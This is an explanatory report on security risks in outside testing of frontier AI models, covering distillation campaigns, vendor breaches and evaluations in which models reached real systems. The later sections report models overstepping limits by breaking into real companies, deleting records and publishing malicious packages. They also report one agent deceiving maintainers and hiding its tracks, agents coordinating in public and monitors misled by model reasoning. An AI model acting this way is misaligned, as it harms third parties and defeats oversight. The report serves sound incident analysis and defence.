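By 2026, developers were much more worried about distillation, which copies what a model can do without access to its weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a stronger model: it can write training examples, spell out its reasoning, clean up training data, or grade the answers of the model being trained.

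According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. CNAS cites one estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, and another that the worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model came to just 6.4 billion tokens.

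In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six firms and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

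How much distillation helps is harder to say. CNAS concedes that measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that these firms would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation weren't worthwhile. Their use of distillation shows that they expect a benefit, but not how large it is. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted, yet makes some of China's strongest models.

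Sokhansanj also objects to calling distillation theft, because distillers mostly collect answers that any customer could get. He accepts that the case would be different if they obtained hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence of that. Anthropic had already reported that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract protected reasoning from its models. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

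Some testers already see reasoning traces, and those with AL2 access would also get token probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls written-out reasoning a prime target for distillation. To test the value of this reasoning, OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security work. Models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

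These traces are also becoming harder to extract through public access. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of defence. O'Shei reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If the defences also work outside those tests, attackers will have more reason to steal a tester's account, which may show the traces openly.

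The medium rating for theft through queries therefore looks too low for some testers. It should arguably be high for distillation under the study's own rule, since queries are the primary mechanism. Hurel and colleagues put distillation and the copying of weights in one category, although the two need different access and have different results. Distillation produces an imitation of the original model, often an imperfect one, while copying the weights reproduces the model exactly.

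Distillation is also hard to spot in a tester's traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query may look innocent, so a developer has to look for patterns across many of them. But *Caliber* (2026) warns that these patterns overlap with those of legitimate heavy users. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable abilities, and a thorough test of a model's coding would also fit that description. Capping a tester's queries gives some protection, as the tester would then struggle to collect 13 million exchanges. An impostor might not need a real tester's account, though. Anthropic found that security research programmes were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened its checks on those routes.

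### Testers with rival clients

A tester can also leak one developer's secrets to another. METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI have each tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Scale AI sells developers training data as well as testing. Hurel and colleagues name competitors as likely thieves, but they mention testers' conflicts of interest only in a suggested contract clause.

Even a tester with ordinary access may learn when a model will launch, what it can do and where its safeguards fail. With deeper access, the tester may see how the developer put together its training data, which the matrix rates high for capability reconstruction. This information can spread without anyone being dishonest. An employee who has learned how one company's filter works can't forget it when designing a test for another, and may later take a job with a third. Because the field is small, a single break-in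 at a tester could expose several developers.

Some of this shared knowledge is useful, though, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. A tester who finds a serious attack should probably try it on every client's model, but the confidentiality terms in a contract like OpenAI's may require the tester to get permission first. Strict separation between clients would protect each developer's secrets, but it could leave a rival's users exposed to a flaw the tester already knows about.

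### Stored attacks

Testers build up collections of attacks that work. In the matrix, these fall under evaluation data and results, which Hurel and colleagues rate high for accidental exposure, medium for safety bypass and low for weaponisation. That seems reasonable for test scores, from which an attacker could at most learn where a model is weak, but too low for a ready-made attack. Anyone who stole a method like UK AISI's against GPT-5.5 before the developer fixed the flaw could use it without the expert work of finding it, and might need only an ordinary account.

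A tester's files may also hold material that is dangerous even without access to a model, such as a helpful-only model's answers about biological weapons, or the unpublished software flaws that EquiStamp considered buying. These files are much smaller than model weights, so they are easier to copy unnoticed.

Attacks lose value as developers fix the flaws behind them, and a tester could limit the danger by deleting old ones. But testers have a good reason to keep old attacks, since rerunning those that broke the last model is a quick way to check the next one.

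## How has access given to vendors leaked?

Outsiders have reached AI developers' models and secrets several times through organisations that had legitimate access. Most of these organisations supplied training data or sold software that other companies use to check their own AI products, rather than testing the developers' models. METR is the only one known to test unreleased models for developers, and the thief who got into its systems took a key that gave access only to public models. The other cases are still relevant because those organisations held keys, accounts, and documents about a developer's methods, as testers do.

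### Two early leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then the weights had spread too widely to recover. Meta hoped the researchers would study problems such as bias and toxic output, but it had not hired them as testers.

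Meta had vetted the applicants, but it had no control after the download. People can pass on a file even if the licence forbids it, and a copied file doesn't expire. With a private endpoint, a developer can close an account the same day it finds a problem.

In the second leak, reported by Business Insider in July 2025, Surge AI left a spreadsheet about its work for Anthropic open to the public on Google Drive. Surge AI pays people to write and grade training examples, and it wasn't testing Anthropic's models. The spreadsheet listed websites that workers could use and others they had to avoid, such as Reddit and the *New York Times*. It stayed public until a journalist asked about it. It contained no keys or weights, so the leak mostly caused embarrassment, though it also gave a small clue to anyone trying to reconstruct how Anthropic trains its models.

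### Mercor

Another vendor that wasn't a tester, Mercor, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free program that lets software call models from many developers in the same way. It is an attractive target because programs that use it often hold keys for several AI companies. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at 95 million a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers who had obtained the maintainer's publishing credentials used them to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. TechRepublic's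 *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* cites a report that these versions were available for only about 40 minutes. This was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with a product that the victims already trust and waits for them to install it.

LiteLLM's failure was that one stolen set of credentials was enough to publish software to everyone. Mercor may have had little chance of spotting the malicious code, but a rule against installing any new version within a day of its release would have kept it out.

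What the thieves took is less clear. They probably took personal data, since a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. Developers worried more that Mercor's files might show how they train their models. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether its proprietary training data had been exposed. As of early April, Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the loss.

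### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, two weeks after the LiteLLM attack, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks, so Anthropic decided against a general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. They were to use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, not to test the model itself.

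On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the account. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access to the model, but weaker evidence of how it got that access.

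According to the press accounts, the group got in as follows:

1. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic and had legitimate access to some of its systems through that job.
2. The group learned how Anthropic had named and located earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, traces part of this knowledge to data that other hackers had taken from Mercor. The group also used internet-sleuthing tools that are common among security researchers, as IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) notes.
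3. The group guessed the address of Mythos from this pattern, and the guess was right.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of activity outside the vendor's environment. Its statement didn't cover the contractor's role, the guessed address or the link to Mercor, so these rest on Bloomberg's reporting. Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) names the vendor or describes its work, so the vendor may or may not have been a tester.

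A week after Bloomberg's report, California's state cybersecurity centre issued a bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Citing public reporting, it listed three intruders, and it repeated Anthropic's assurance that the company had revoked their access and had no other concerns about access control. The bulletin gets the release date wrong by a week and contains no independent findings about the breach. Bloomberg had reported that the group still had access when its story appeared, so they had it for at least two weeks.

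The most obvious failure was relying on an address that people could guess. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, told eSecurity Planet (*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*) that the users reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". A request to an endpoint normally includes a credential and the name of the model the user wants. If Fry is right, the system checked that the credential was valid but not that it covered Mythos, so the contractor's permission was too broad and only the obscurity of the name protected the model. Anthropic may have weakened that protection earlier by leaving details of the model in a publicly accessible database, which is how *Fortune* first learned that Mythos existed.

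Monitoring seems to have failed as well. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests it hadn't noticed two weeks of use by people outside the programme. A vendor's shared environment would make such use harder to detect, because an intruder's requests are mixed in with those of the vendor's own staff.

The group told Bloomberg that it was curious and had no interest in cyberattacks, and no public evidence contradicts this. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had, but this is speculation. He argued more convincingly that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and that each of them was a possible source of a leak.

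### Keys held by testing software

Comet makes Opik, a platform that companies use to test and monitor their own AI applications. A customer might use it to have one model grade another's answers. To do this, Opik has to call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so it stores API keys for them. Comet supplies testing tools but doesn't test frontier models on a developer's behalf.

*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) is based on Comet's own notice of the breach, *Opik Security Incident: October 2026*, by Nimrod Lahav. Between 24 and 26 October, an intruder used a key belonging to an inactive account to enter several of Comet's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights and couldn't open customers' workspaces, but a flaw in Opik's settings let the intruder obtain 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. The intruder also tried to exploit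 the flaw on other Comet systems.

Comet hasn't explained exactly how the keys leaked, but its fix strongly suggests how it happened. Opik hides a key once a user has saved it, but still sends it to the AI company with every request. Someone who could change the address for those requests to that of their own server, while leaving the saved key in place, would receive the key with the next request. Opik now makes users enter the key again whenever they change the address, and it restricts which addresses they can choose.

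Three controls failed here. The idle account should have lost its access, its key should have expired, and permission to edit a setting shouldn't have let anyone take the key. Comet learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. Comet says, based on its access logs, that the intruder reached no customer data and none of the keys that customers had stored.

SecurityWeek reported that Braintrust, another platform for evaluating AI applications, discovered a breach on 4 May 2026 after someone alerted it to suspicious behaviour. The attackers had compromised an internal cloud account that probably gave them access to the keys Braintrust's customers used to call AI models. Braintrust advised every customer to replace their keys. It had kept many organisations' keys within reach of one account, so breaking into that account was far more useful to attackers than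 breaking into any single customer's.

### A tester's own breach

METR (2026) gives a tester's own account of two intrusion incidents in 2026. METR sorts its data and credentials by sensitivity. Most of its researchers can use keys to public models, which are in a lower category. Keys to unreleased models, to hidden reasoning or to models without their normal safeguards are in a higher category, behind information barriers. Details of a developer's training methods or release dates are in the highest category.

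In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to the higher categories was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. Visitors were supposed to log in through Google, but the application, which the researcher had used AI to write, had a flaw that silently switched the login off. For several days, anyone on the internet could open it. An attacker found the application, and METR suspects they did so by searching lists of newly registered websites for words connected with AI. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent gave it.

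Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits for a developer's public models. METR didn't notice, partly because it is used to heavy usage and strange error messages when it tests unreleased models. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit.

Three controls failed: a work credential was stored on a personal server, a login let everyone in when it broke, and a key had no spending limit. But the separation between categories held, and the stolen key gave no access to anything secret because the researcher had never had a key that did.

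The second incident came closer to the sensitive material. In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to access frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. A bug allowed outsiders to reach unpublished results, and the database mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private.

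METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. Calif, a security company it had hired, checked its findings on the first incident. METR showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording. It has since hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner, moved public services to separate systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. METR deserves credit for publishing the details, since a tester that depends on developers' goodwill has good reason to keep such incidents quiet. Other testers may have had similar incidents and said nothing, so METR's record doesn't show that it is less secure than other testers.

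### How the risk adds up

Even if each vendor is fairly secure, a developer with many of them faces a substantial combined risk. Suppose a developer uses 20 vendors, and each has a 3% chance of a compromise in a given year. The 3% is only an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable figure. If the vendors' fortunes are independent, the chance that all 20 get through the year safely is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 54%. The chance of at least one compromise is the remainder:

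1 − (1 − 0.03)^20 ≈ 46%

The same calculation gives a risk of 78% for 50 organisations, roughly the number that Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing. Halving the number of vendors from 20 to 10 reduces the risk to about 26%, and so does keeping all 20 and halving each one's chance of a compromise. A developer that can't judge its vendors' security may therefore find it easier to use fewer of them. But the calculation counts every compromise equally, even though a thief who takes a key to public models does much less harm than one who takes a helpful-only model.

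The assumption of independence is doubtful, partly because vendors use the same software. Comet says its product Opik depends directly on LiteLLM, the program through which attackers reached Mercor, so a tampered version of LiteLLM could reach both companies on the same day. That doesn't mean LiteLLM caused Comet's breach in October, and Comet says it has no evidence that the idle account's key leaked from its own systems.

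Attackers struck LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026. In May, the company had accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. Five months later, an attacker used it to get into the tool. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the attacker then stole three tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and published a version that collected users' passwords and keys. That version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

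If each vendor's risk stays the same, shared weaknesses make it less likely that any vendor is compromised in a given year, but more likely that many are. Suppose each vendor's yearly risk is still 3%, but this includes a 2% chance of a single event, such as a poisoned program, that compromises all 20 at once. The chance of at least one compromise then falls from 46% to about 20%, because more of the compromises happen together. But the chance that five or more vendors are compromised in the same year rises from about 1 in 3,900 to at least 1 in 50. A developer that had planned for one breach at a time would be badly unprepared for such a year.

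One breach can also lead to another. If the reports about Mythos are right, data stolen from Mercor helped a different group get into a different vendor's environment two weeks later. A developer that hears of a breach at one vendor should ask what the stolen material would help someone do at its other vendors, and change any names, addresses or keys that the thieves could work out from it.

Developers also share vendors. Mercor's breach worried Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems, and a single evaluation partner had built all the tests behind them. If every developer used only the same few trusted testers, breaches would probably be rarer, but each would do more damage.

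## What happened when tests run by outside firms reached real systems?

The security firm Irregular was the evaluation partner in those four incidents. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real organisations' computers while taking Irregular's tests. These cases differ from the leaks described so far, in which people got into AI systems through a vendor.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises on simulated company networks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access a sensitive database without attracting attention. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that accompany its public products. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines they worked on could reach the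 internet, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic went looking because of another company's accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test, which involved no outside tester, and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It turned up three incidents, each with a different model and a different fictional scenario:

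- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, because the company's web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
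- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

The break-ins took little skill, since the models mostly exploited weak passwords and pages that required no login. Anthropic could at first contact only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

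Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the count was incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found those tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. The tests included a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

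Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with traces of internet use, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months and was found only because Anthropic was preparing its files for an outsider to read.

### Who told whom, and when

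The public learned about the other developers piece by piece over seven weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems | Nobody until August |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents | Nobody until late July |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | Google, in July |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic |
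| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the organisations it can reach | Irregular and two victims |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI, and tells the other affected developers at about the same time | OpenAI, Meta and Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report and names Irregular | The public |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its case | The public |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case | The public |
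| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether other clients had the same problem | No one new |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident | The public |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case, and Irregular confirms that all four developers' cases were one issue | The public |

OpenAI's case also involved the shared name. Its model exploited a basic flaw in a real website, then found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI reported no known impact beyond the site's own data. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such accidents, quotes press reports on Meta's and Google's cases. Meta told CNN that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw at another company. Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one intrusion and used credentials found in a public repository in two others. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the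 company was real.

Meta and Google both spoke after journalists had the story. Google had known since July, but told the *Wall Street Journal* that the break-ins didn't warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped. This is a poor reason for staying quiet, because the owners of other systems had an interest in knowing that a widely used hacking test could reach those systems, whatever Gemini did there. Google's silence counts against a theory, mentioned by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the developers were staging a stunt to show off their models.

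When a journalist asked Irregular whether it had other affected clients, its spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and gave no details. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm also wouldn't say whether its claim of "no current open issues" referred to faulty settings or to break-ins it hadn't yet disclosed. Irregular later explained that it had timed its account to follow its customers' public comments. Its contracts may have required this, but it let each developer decide when the public would hear about a fault they all shared.

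Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. Anthropic, however, found the problem and told Irregular, which warned OpenAI within two days. None of the published accounts suggests that Irregular would have found the problem alone.

### Why nobody caught it sooner

The open connection matters most, because none of these attacks could have left a sealed network. Anyone could have found it by trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic lists carefully checking every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It describes the cause as both a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration, so the two companies seem to have had different ideas of how the environment worked, and neither checked whether its own idea was correct.

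The shared name explains why one company became a target several times. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but the real site was obscure and Irregular's check missed it. A single check can also go out of date, since someone can register the name later. Test builders could use web addresses ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, though the model might recognize from such an address that it is in a test. The shared name doesn't explain all the incidents. One of Anthropic's other incidents went through PyPI, and another began with a scan of thousands of unrelated addresses.

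According to Anthropic, none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says that in the test with the shared name, the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both can be true, because telling a model where its target is doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere.

Anthropic later tested how much it would have helped to give the models better information, by restarting them partway through the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A written scope takes little effort to produce and would probably have prevented some of the damage, but a tester can't rely on it to contain a model.

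Live monitoring could have limited the rest. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, enough time for a person to intervene after an alert. Irregular argues that such alerts are hard to design because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and ordinary security tools flag nearly all of them. The dangerous ones occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in.

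Someone reading transcripts has to judge what the model is trying to do, but someone watching network traffic does not. If an environment has no permitted route to the internet, any successful connection is a reason to stop the test. A model's reasoning can also mislead transcript monitors. Anthropic tried monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat the model's environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour.

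A rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't very reassuring either, given how many simulations a release involves. Irregular says it runs at least thousands of them across several models. If the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 39% over 5,000 runs and 86% over 20,000.

The clients could have caught all of this themselves. Anthropic accepts that both it and Irregular could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The usual schedule probably made that harder, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests. A client that wants to inspect the environment first has to do so before that period begins or accept a later result.

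### How the companies divide the blame

Anthropic went furthest in accepting responsibility. It named failings on both sides, then said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic did not admit fault by saying this, but it did commit to repairs that don't depend on its vendor. OpenAI described a fault in the testing environment, reported what Irregular was doing about it, and promised to review how it manages outside tests. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular attributed the shared name to "human oversight" and said that internet access had been available unintentionally, but did not explain who was supposed to have blocked it.

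Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how many evaluation scenarios were involved. Irregular says there was one, while Anthropic counts a different scenario in each of its first three incidents. Constantin dates the incidents to May, which fits Google's case but not Anthropic's cases from January and April. The most likely explanation is that the shared name affected one scenario, which several developers used, while the open connection affected several scenarios over a few months. If so, withdrawing the one scenario would have left the open connection, the more serious fault, in place.

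Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about the models. Irregular sees nothing notable in how any particular model behaved, because the real site was badly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. In July, Anthropic took a similar view, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September, conceding that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model favours evidence that lets it carry on.

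The later view has better evidence. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the output the model had received during the attack, piece by piece and without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, now looks partly like luck, since the model usually went on attacking when Anthropic restarted it. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models were in a simulation and said so before they acted.

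The testers still bear responsibility. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened in a properly isolated environment. Irregular also had more warning than most companies. Its earlier paper, *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, described agents that exploited flaws, disabled security software and smuggled out secrets without anyone telling them to attack. Those agents ran on ordinary public models. The research therefore suggested that testers should not rely on a model to stay inside the test environment.

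### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular defends some use of the internet in testing, saying that controlled access is "at times critical" for realism. Real attackers rely on the internet, so a test without it may make a model look less dangerous than it is, and the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

The argument doesn't excuse Irregular's incidents. Those exercises were supposed to be isolated, and the prompts described them to the models as isolated. Nobody had decided that realism was worth the risk. The false description may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat every real system they found as part of the exercise.

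The argument for giving models internet access is stronger for future tests. An attacker looks up documentation, downloads tools and rents servers, so a model that can't do the same is at a disadvantage. But most of this requires only reading and downloading, not logging in to strangers' systems or sending them messages. A tester can keep copies of software libraries and manuals inside the test environment, or allow connections only to approved sites. If the test involves deceiving people, the tester can recruit consenting participants.

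Filtered connections can also fail, so someone still needs to watch them. In OpenAI's internal Hugging Face incident, the models got out through a flaw in the program that supplied them with approved software packages. If someone is watching the connection, Irregular's claim is reasonable for some tests, but it supports much less than open access.

### The UK institute's open connection

UK AISI let its agents use the internet so they could fetch tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

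UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about one in five), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The rate for Mythos 5 is far above Irregular's figure of under 1 in 10,000, but the two aren't directly comparable, because UK AISI's agents knew they had internet access, the task was very hard, and many of the actions belonged to one long campaign by a single agent.

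In that campaign, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code, pressed a maintainer to accept it, and sent messages to others. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and Willison quotes UK AISI's technical report as saying that the agent briefly had access to that environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

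Agents also found one another. One left public messages offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A tester running several models at once can't rely on separate machines to isolate them if they can all post to the same website.

The causes partly match those at Irregular. UK AISI set a clearer scope than Irregular did, because its prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems they couldn't. But the prompt gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That error can't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

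UK AISI's monitoring worked better than Irregular's, although the institute hadn't designed it for this purpose. On the morning of 28 July, its general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They were somewhat lucky that the agent used Tor, because ordinary web traffic might not have set off an alert.

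The institute could have been more cautious. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its escape, UK AISI published a finding that models cheated in all its tests of hacking ability. Four days later, it began this evaluation with open internet access. Anthropic had also known since 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In its account, Anthropic mentions notifying Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but not other testers running the same model. A warning that weekend might have prevented most of what followed.

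UK AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour in a controlled evaluation. The evaluation did reveal something important, since the institute had never seen a model target real people in this way. But it wasn't controlled in the sense that matters to the maintainers, because they hadn't agreed to take part and didn't know that an AI model had invented the people writing to them.

### Trajectory Labs

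Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, described three events in October 2026 in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. During an outside evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit), agents probed Epoch AI's site for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They reached no private data.

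The damage was slight, but this test was for misaligned behaviour, while Irregular and UK AISI were measuring how well models could hack. A tester that isolates only its hacking tests from real systems may miss part of the danger. The three testers were a specialist security vendor, a government body and a company with a public mission, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing one type of tester over another.

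### What has changed

UK AISI made the most specific promises. During the incident, it stopped all related tests and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then said it would build detailed network controls into its hacking tests, as it already had for its other evaluations, and would require a reason for each request for internet access. It also promised monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. On 1 October, it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

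It has also moved some of this research into simulations. In September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Testers can evidently look for this behaviour without exposing real programmers to it, although a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently outside one.

Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without protections against hacking. Anthropic has also added live monitoring and hardened its own test environments. Its pre-release checks now include a deliberately faulty capture-the-flag exercise, in which the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. The addition is sensible because Anthropic had never tested a model in an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.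 Besides reviewing its outside testing, OpenAI has promised to meet with other developers, testers and national institutes to agree on common practices.

Irregular withdrew the affected test and said it would recheck invented names before every run, read more transcripts by hand and document each setup with its clients. It has also formed an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the firm gave few details of its fixes. Irregular left its recommendations on internet access for a white paper, which OpenAI planned to contribute to. A client deciding whether to hire Irregular again would need details missing from the published account, above all who checks the network boundary and how.

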